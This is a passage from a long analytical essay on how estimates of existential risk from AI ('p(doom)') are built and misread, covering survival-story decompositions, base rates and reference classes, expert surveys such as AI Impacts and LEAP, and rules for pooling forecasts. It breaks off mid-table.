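0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

The three philosophers offer this as one example among several. Giving each story a 50% chance produces a total risk of 6.25%, and giving each 90% produces 0.01%. An "alignment fan" who gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, gets 21.6%. The philosophers themselves conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. To get a total below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will hold must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of success above 75%.

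The 66% from the survival stories can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%. The 66% covers a few thousand years rather than the decades to 2070, and it includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not AI rule that leaves people free in their private lives.

The calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, since the failure of each survival story is a step toward doom. But people who avoid extreme answers will find it easier to give a survival story a 10% chance than to give a premise in an argument for doom a 90% chance, although both answers have the same effect on the product. The 10% sounds cautious, while the 90% sounds overconfident.

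The number of survival stories also affects the estimate. If the pessimist thought of a fifth story and gave it 10% too, the risk would fall from 66% to 59%. Support theory suggests that a long list of ways to survive would make survival seem more likely, just as a long list of dangers makes disaster seem more likely.

Some critics of Carlsmith want a different split, in which survival depends on many things going right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that the report focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this framing may bias readers toward low estimates. If reaching safety took three achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity would have a 51% chance of success and the risk would be 49%.

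This version can mislead in the other direction. Harms describes a forecaster who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Having no better estimate, the forecaster gives each year a 99% chance of survival and ends up with a 63% chance of doom without having learned anything about AI.

Lists of alternative disasters have a similar weakness. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that many small overestimates add up to a large one. If ten separate dangers each have a true probability of 2% and a forecaster gives each 4%, the total comes to 40% instead of 20%. The post adds that few people write out such a sum, and that they are more likely to say AI could go wrong in many ways, which leaves listeners to overestimate the total themselves.

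### Checking the parts against the whole

When people give moderate answers to every question, the way they split the problem pushes the total in a predictable direction:

| What the forecaster lists | How the answers combine | Usual effect on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative causes of disaster | Add them, less any overlap | Higher |
| Steps that disaster requires | Multiply them | Lower |
| Alternative ways to survive | Multiply their chances of failure | Lower |
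| Steps that survival requires | Multiply them and subtract from 100% | Higher |

These tendencies don't always hold, as the studies of atypical examples show, and they don't establish which answer is closer to the truth. A direct estimate may be too high because the forecaster has a vivid story in mind, or too low because they have forgotten most of the ways things could go wrong.

A forecaster can at least find out whether the two answers agree. It's best to write down the probability of the whole before working on the parts, because anyone who multiplies first will be tempted to copy the result. Routes that the chain leaves out need their own entry:

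P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through the listed steps) + P(catastrophe in any other way).

Kokotajlo's conditional probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 44%, but his estimate of the total risk is 65%. These figures are consistent if he assigns the other 21% to catastrophes in which at least one of the premises is false. If he thinks such catastrophes are unlikely, he has to raise some of his conditional probabilities or lower his total.

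It also helps to split the same risk again with fewer steps. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, with three premises: the systems become possible (65%), alignment is much harder (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%. His second figure is 35% rather than 40% because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build such systems. He had put the chance of strong incentives at 80%, so the two versions together imply a probability x for the case without them:

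0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%, so x = 15%.

Carlsmith never stated this 15%, but he could ask himself whether he believes it.

The short version should have produced a slightly higher probability than the long one, because any future that meets all six premises also meets these three. Instead, the short version gives 4.6% and the long version gives 5.1%. The gap is far smaller than his uncertainty about any single premise, and raising the short version's last figure from 20% to 23% would close it.

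## Base rates: what a percentage is a share of

Even when a forecaster's parts and total agree, readers can misunderstand the total by taking it as a share of the wrong thing. A base rate is how often an event occurs in some group or period, which statisticians call the reference class, before considering evidence about a particular case. People use "base-rate confusion" to describe several different mistakes, which need different corrections.

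### What "a 30% chance of rain" means in five cities

A probability for a single event, such as rain tomorrow, doesn't come with a reference class. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what such a forecast means. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases with weather conditions like today's.

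About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. On that reading, it will certainly rain. Some people explained in their own words that the figure meant 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain, and one woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

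Long experience with percentage forecasts of rain did not reliably help people understand them. Newspapers and broadcasters in Amsterdam had used them since 1975 and those in Athens did not use them, but exposure explained little of the difference in understanding between cities. American college students make the same mistakes. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports on a later study of 450 of them, whose lead researcher said that only about half the population reads a rain forecast correctly.

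The same confusion affects medical risks. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had one, but many patients thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

A 10% chance that AI kills everyone could likewise be mistaken for a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Both imply about 800 million deaths on average, but the first leaves a 90% chance that AI kills nobody, while the second means that 90% of people are sure to survive. The mistake is especially easy with surveys like LEAP, which define a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Readers may also take the 10% as the share of experts who expect extinction, as some people did with the meteorologists.

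Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class. A weather forecaster can refer to days with similar conditions, but nobody has a set of similar worlds in which to count extinctions. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Outsiders can check whether someone's 10% forecasts have been reliable on other questions, but not whether that reliability extends to AI.

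An earlier study of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, concluded instead that people understood the percentage but misunderstood the event. Many thought the forecast meant rain somewhere in the forecast area rather than at any given point. Estimates of p(doom) can cause both problems, because the event varies with the speaker and the reference class is missing.

### Ignoring the base rate and reversing a probability

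*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes a classic 1978 experiment on doctors. Researchers told them that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely it is that a person who tests positive has the disease. The most common answer, from 45% of the doctors, was 95%. Only 18% gave the right answer, 2%.

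Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and presumably tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so only one of about 51 positive results is correct, or 2%. Doctors who answered 95% seem to have ignored the base rate of one in 1,000, a mistake called base-rate neglect.

A related mistake, the inverse error, is to confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives a numerical example. Suppose that 1% of women who have a mammogram have breast cancer, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. The probability of a positive result given cancer is 90%. The probability of cancer given a positive result is

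(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%.

Anyone who mistakes the first probability for the second also leaves out the base rate, because the test's 90% detection rate doesn't depend on how rare cancer is. People who don't confuse the two can still give the base rate too little weight, or too much. Johnson and Tubau note that people often answer such problems with the base rate alone, so neglecting it can't explain every wrong answer.

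The base rate depends on which group takes the test. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes prenatal screening for chromosomal abnormalities that affect 1 in 1,000 pregnancies when the mother is 20 and 1 in 38 when she is 42. A positive result from the same test means a 2% chance of an abnormality at age 20 and a 34% chance at age 42.

The inverse error is easy to make with AI forecasts too. Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI. Their combined answer was 35%. This is the probability of AI as the cause given a catastrophe, not the probability that AI causes one. To get from one to the other, a reader needs the base rate of catastrophes, which Metaculus forecasts put at 18% for this century, as Tamay reported in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*. Multiplying the two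 gives

18% × 35% ≈ 6%.

The forecasts are several years old and may come from different dates, so the 6% is only an illustration. But a headline that gave AI "a 35% chance of causing a global catastrophe" would have overstated these forecasters' estimate almost sixfold.

### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

In 2026, LEAP asked its experts about AI catastrophes and about equally deadly catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

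The 15% for catastrophe from any cause already includes the 10% for AI catastrophe, so adding them would count AI twice. Subtracting the 10% from the 15% leaves a 5% chance that catastrophe happens but AI causes none of it. The chance of a non-AI catastrophe could be higher than 5%, because some futures may contain both kinds.

The institute also divided each expert's AI risk by that expert's total risk. AI's median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. The probability of only non-AI catastrophes would then be about 5% in both scenarios. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that nearly all the extra danger the experts see in rapid progress comes from AI.

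Other estimates give AI a similar share of very different totals. The figures for Metaculus and Toby Ord come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

| Estimate | Any cause | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress: a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 15% | 10% | 67% |
| Metaculus, March 2026: extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% | about 3% | about 60% |
| Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century | 16.7% | about 10% | about 60% |

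*The Economics of p(doom)* describes Ord's figure as the probability of extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader. The abbreviation "x-risk" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either event, from any cause. In his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers had to explain that he would use the term only for extinction from AI.

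A share also doesn't measure the size of the risk. AI would still account for 67% of the danger if the probabilities were 0.1% and 0.15% instead of 10% and 15%. The share can rise when the world becomes safer. If better vaccines and diplomacy halved the 5% that doesn't involve AI, AI's share would go up from 67% to 80%, though AI would be no more dangerous than before.

AI is hard to separate from other causes of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the catastrophe in its question both as "directly caused by AI" and, more broadly, as "AI-related". Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks. The two groups may therefore disagree partly about how to classify a catastrophe rather than how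 likely it is.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses an AI system that helps people make and use a biological weapon. Such an attack could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. Suppose the 15% total consists of 6% for AI systems acting on their own, 4% for pandemics that people cause with AI's help, and 5% for everything else. AI's share is 40% if those pandemics don't count as AI catastrophes and 67% if they do. If half of those pandemics would have happened without AI, AI adds only 8 percentage points to the total risk. A policymaker deciding whether to restrict AI needs this figure, which can't be calculated from either share alone.

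### Which past events resemble advanced AI?

Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. To do this for extinction from AI, they have to decide what kind of event it would be. The answer can change the starting point by a factor of several hundred:

| If advanced AI is like | Suggested chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| A natural hazard | Probably at most 0.1% per century |
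| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | About 0.6% to 6% |
| The arrival of a more intelligent species | About 0.1% to 50% |

The first row comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the natural risk is probably lower than that too. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

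Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, so the long record of survival might be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this bias and found that it would seriously distort the result only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science much sooner than they did. The researchers consider that implausible. But their limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons and AI are new, and the researchers think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones.

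Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1%, roughly 150 times the most cautious of these limits. He therefore expects AI to be far more dangerous than asteroids and volcanoes have been. The comparison can't show that he is wrong, because the fossil record covers a period without superintelligent AI.

Disasters that most people survive have higher historical base rates. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. Based on how frequency falls with severity, the post estimates that events killing 10% happen about once in 500 years. At that rate, the chance of one between now and 2100 is about 14%, twice the 7% total that the LEAP experts' answers imply if AI progress is slow. The experts may be giving more weight to the decades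 since 1960, when famines and major wars became rarer.

For the other two rows of the table, Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected evidence on earlier inventions and on species that displaced others. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, but a record without failures doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that starts from an open-minded guess and updates it. After n inventions without an extinction, the rule gives the next one a risk of

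0.5 / (n + 1).

The estimated risk is about 6% if seven past inventions count as threatening, and about 0.6% if 81 do. The estimate therefore depends largely on which inventions seem to have been threatening in their day, and on the starting guess.

The comparison with species has a similar problem, because the same extinctions give different percentages depending on which species are counted. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a more intelligent newcomer, that suggests a 50% risk. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for great apes is 50% divided by 8, or about 6%. Among some 450 species of primate, the average is 0.1%.

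There are reasons to take this comparison seriously. Many arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. Humans also seem to have killed off 62–80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, which they reached suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors. But humans killed animals by hunting them and taking over their habitats, and AI may have no reason to do either. People can also try to design AI that won't harm them, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans turned out.

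Even the 50% is a share of species, not the probability that any particular species died out. The animals that disappeared were mostly large and slow to breed. Humans live in almost every environment on Earth, and *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is hard to do by accident, but thinks it becomes more likely if something is pursuing a goal.

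### Whether any reference class is good enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that animal extinctions and past industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Car insurers, by contrast, have records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, because physics links the two. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), written after Hubinger's statement in September 2026, makes a similar contrast with epidemiologists, who had earlier outbreaks to study during the COVID pandemic.

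This is a good reason not to treat any figure in the table as a measurement, but not a reason to think the risk is small. If AI is too unusual for the fate of the megafauna to be informative, the harmless record of earlier inventions isn't very reassuring either. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that AI differs from other cases in degree. A country leaving the eurozone would have been unprecedented in 2015, but forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties.

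Critics of the method call these arguments "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low estimate. Only the megafauna comparison, with humans as the sole example, gives an extinction risk of around 50% or higher. Someone who uses p(doom) to mean extinction and puts it at 80% must therefore rely on that comparison or on specific arguments about AI.

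Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across all the classes. The estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI might come to control range from 5% to 60%. The second range is higher partly because people and their organizations have often taken over resources without killing everyone who used them before. It is also a range of expected shares, not probabilities, so 20% could mean that AI will certainly control a fifth of the world's resources or that there is a one-in-five chance it will control them all.

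## From many experts to one figure

A survey involves another step, which is combining hundreds of answers into one figure. Most surveys of AI risk report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the survey behind many of the best-known figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022, when 738 AI researchers took part, and 2023, when 2,778 did. All of them had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The group also ran the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon".

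### Four questions about the worst outcome

Most participants in 2023 gave two estimates of the chance of something like extinction. For one estimate, each person answered one of three questions, chosen at random. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

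The other estimate came from a question that everybody received. They were told to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
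| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The impact is extremely bad, given such machines | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the first three shares as people who answered more than 10%, and sometimes as people who answered at least 10%. The second description must be right, because if 51% had answered more than 10% on the control question, the median answer to that question would also be more than 10%.

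Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The analysts made a similar error when they judged an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break more likely than a diplomatic break alone.

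AI Impacts defends its headline result by arguing that a wider event is at least as likely as a narrower one, so if the risk within 100 years is 5%, the risk over all time is at least 5%. The same argument applied to the control question would put the general risk at 10% or more, yet the median answer to the direct question about general risk was 5%. The answers don't follow this rule closely enough to support either minimum.

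The format of the last question probably mattered as well. Its mean answer was 9%, lower than the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports for the first question. It should have been higher, because "extremely bad" is a wider category than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists. One likely reason for the lower mean is that the five impacts had to add up to 100%, so people had to take probability from good outcomes to give it to bad ones.

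### What a median of 5% leaves out

A mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% can describe the same 1,321 answers because a minority of respondents gave very high ones. Of these respondents, 53% gave less than 10%. If their answers averaged 2%, the other 47% must have averaged

(16.2 − 0.53 × 2) / 0.47 ≈ 32%.

A reader who hears only "5%" would not guess that nearly half of the group may think the danger is several times larger.

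The median can also stay the same while opinions change. On the question about extremely bad impacts, the median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median probably stayed at 5% because so many people answer with exactly that number.

When experts divide into camps, their average may represent the views of very few of them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. On a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the whole group averaged 3.1, close to neutral, but industry professionals averaged 3.6 and safety researchers 1.6. Safety researchers made up about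 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship program. If each group's average stayed the same, a sample with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would have averaged 2.4, which is mild disagreement.

### "Half of AI researchers"

After the 2022 survey, people began saying that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Two results from that year could support something like this claim. The median answer to the control question was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. On the question about extremely bad impacts, 48% gave at least 10%.

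Only 162 people answered the control question in 2022. A random sample of that size can easily differ from the true share by eight percentage points. Another 149 people answered the general question about AI advances, and their median was 5%. Quoting only the control question means choosing the wording that produced the highest number.

The claim also reduces "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to extinction. AI Impacts says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. It adds that there is some evidence the fraction is low, because several people wrote in other kinds of disaster. When the median is 10%, "half give at least 10%" is true, but so is "half give at most 10%", which sounds much more reassuring.

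In January 2024 the headlines used the median from the new survey instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This version repeats the problem with the event, and it presents the median as if the researchers agreed on it. Grace and colleagues summarize the results more carefully, writing that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

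### The researchers who did not answer

"Half of AI researchers" should at least be "half of the researchers who replied". About 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2022 survey, and 15% took the 2023 one. Of every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 took part, and about 7 of those 15 would have given at least 10% on the general question. The true share would be 7% if none of the other 85 agreed with them and 92% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey represents the whole field only if the researchers who didn't reply resemble those who did.

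Scientific American's article suggests that the survey may have been biased toward alarmism. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, and that the survey treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying them more, perhaps $100 each, to raise the response rate.

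AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26% but suggested around 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients wouldn't have known that extinction would come up. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few can have quit in protest at the questions. Some of the bias may even lower the estimates, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

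The group's strongest evidence comes from people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of worry about extinction, and their median was also 5%. This makes it implausible that a few activists produced the result. But matching medians don't show that the two groups hold the same views, because the median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023 even as the share of worried answers fell by ten points. Comparing the full distributions would be a better test.

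Grace and colleagues agree that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. They point to a large inconsistency in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. AI Impacts still sees value in the survey because many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried. The answers refute that assumption even if they are poor forecasts.

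### Medians do not add up

Suppose a survey asks about two disasters that can't both happen, such as a permanent AI takeover and an engineered pandemic that leaves nobody alive. Three experts answer:

| | Takeover | Pandemic | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Expert 3 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Mean | 7.3% | 7.3% | 14.7% |

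A newspaper that printed the two medians would leave readers thinking that experts put the total risk at about 4%. But two of the three experts put it at 20%, and the median for the total is also 20%. Experts 1 and 3 are equally worried but expect different disasters, so each disaster gets only one high estimate, which doesn't raise its median.

Adding medians can also overstate the total. Suppose three experts each estimate two parts of a risk, and they answer 10% and 0%, 10% and 10%, and 0% and 10%. The median for each part is 10%, which suggests a total of 20%. But the experts' own totals are 10%, 20% and 10%, with a median of 10%.

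The means in the table do add up, apart from rounding. This is always true for mutually exclusive events, because adding each expert's probabilities and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then adding. Readers can't calculate the median for the total from the published medians of the parts, so a survey organizer who wants that median has to ask about the total, or add up each respondent's answers before taking the median.

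### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress, but the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario at the end of 2030.

A footnote in the report described yet another question, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The three versions can have very different answers. Imagine a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected vote share is

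0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%.

A second forecaster thinks rapid progress is 30% likely but expects the panel to be hard to impress, with 70% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 3% if it doesn't:

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3% ≈ 23%.

Both would answer about 23%, although one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does.

The right answer depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses squared error, which rewards the average of the possible vote shares, so the first forecaster should say 22.5%. If it used absolute error, the same forecaster should say 15%, the most likely share, but few people work this out during a long survey.

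In November 2025, a reader on an online forum pointed out that calling a scenario "best matching" is a weaker claim than saying it will happen, and a researcher from the Forecasting Research Institute agreed to add the phrase. The researcher defended presenting the answers as probabilities, because in 2030 the institute can score forecasts of what the panel will say. After more argument, and with help from a second critic, the institute changed the wording. According to an update on the institute's announcement, by early December the report said that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

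Correcting the description did not fix the data. The question ran to more than three pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having answered with a probability instead of a predicted vote share. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% mixes vote shares and probabilities in unknown proportions. One of the institute's researchers replied, fairly, that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. But of the survey's 18 questions, this one most directly addressed how far AI would advance by 2030.

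Field's paper seems to contain the opposite mistake, reporting a 10% chance as the answer of 10% of the experts. It says that in an AI Impacts survey the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061 and that "10% answered 2026". Participants in those surveys match several years with several probabilities, and AI Impacts averages their answers into a forecast, such as a 10% chance by a certain year.

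Other surveys report only the share of people who hold a view. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of computational linguists in a 2022 survey thought it "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Some of that 36% may have meant a probability of 1% and others 50%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that policy view with a p(doom) of 2% or 80%.

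### The persuasion tournament and the answer scale

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
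| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', so a single figure for the whole tournament would depend heavily on whom the organizers recruited. A median of everyone's estimates would mostly reflect the superforecasters, because the 88 superforecasters outnumbered the 59 experts on particular risks and the 15 general experts combined.

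These figures can't be compared directly with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey. The tournament's question covers only extinction by 2100, while the survey's general question also includes disempowerment and has no deadline. Both differences should make the tournament's numbers lower.

A companion survey of college graduates showed how much the way a question is asked can affect the answer. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Another version first listed the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median for that version was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

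This comparison changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had the effect. People who have to enter a percentage may think mainly of whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Those who have just read about lightning may look for a number that sounds rarer, and 1 in 15 million is fifty times rarer than that example. Neither answer seems to be a belief people held before the survey.

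AI Impacts doubts that its own 5% has this problem. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would have chosen 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that they all meant tiny fractions of a percent. People who had thought a lot about the topic gave similar or slightly higher answers, although they should have had more practice with small probabilities. These are good reasons to think the scale didn't distort the middle of the distribution, but they don't apply to the lowest answers. AI Impacts says it wouldn't be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

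Some answer scales remove such distinctions. At a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares asked the general AI Impacts question with seven answer boxes. The lowest was "under 5%", so a superforecaster's 0.38% and a graduate's 1 in 15 million would have gone into the same box and been counted as 2.5% in the analysis. Five of the seven boxes started at 20% or higher. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was 40–60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who chose to attend such a talk are not typical. They also added an assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", so the two medians differ in respondents, condition, scale and date.

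### What each way of pooling assumes

Besides the mean and the median, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. For n forecasters, one multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

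Suppose five forecasters estimate the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The second column of results shows the effect of changing the lowest estimate from 0.1% to one in a million.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | Lowest answer is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.7% | 1.0% |

A person who thought that one of the five forecasters was right, and that each was equally likely to be, would hold the mean as their own probability. The highest answers affect the mean most. The forecaster at 60% contributes 12 points, so the mean would be at least 12% even if the other four answered 0%. If one in twenty respondents to a large survey carelessly typed 90% when they would have answered 5% after some thought, the mean would rise by more than four points.

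The median uses the order of the answers and ignores the distances between them. If the forecaster at 60% moved to 99%, the median would stay at 5%. That is sensible if extreme answers are mostly mistakes, but it discards information if the people who give them have studied the problem more carefully than the rest.

The geometric mean of odds treats the forecasters as having weighed evidence, and it measures their disagreement by the ratio of their odds. On this measure, 1% and 0.01% are about as far apart as 50% and 99%. The rule is attractive because if new evidence doubles everybody's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether the group updates before or after pooling. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. For two forecasters at 1% and 50%, that mean is 25.5%, and doubling the corresponding odds gives about 41%. If the forecasters double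 their own odds first, they reach about 2% and 67%, and the mean is 34%.

But the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small answers, and a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. For the three experts above, it gives 0% for takeover, 0% for the pandemic and 12% for either one. The method makes sense only if people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, and the survey of college graduates suggests that many can't. AI Impacts can say that the tiny fractions behind its answers of 0% and 1% hardly affect the mean or the median, but it couldn't say that about the geometric mean of odds.

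Organizers sometimes use more than one rule for combining forecasts in the same project. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' forecasts to estimate when machines will outperform humans but emphasized medians for the risk of extinction. LEAP gave an average for the scenario question and medians for its 2026 risk forecasts. Both choices are defensible, but "the experts think" can then refer to either an average or a median.

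The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and skeptics shows when the choice of rule matters. The last two columns of the table pool the two groups' medians as if each group were one forecaster:

| Outcome | Worried | Skeptical | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
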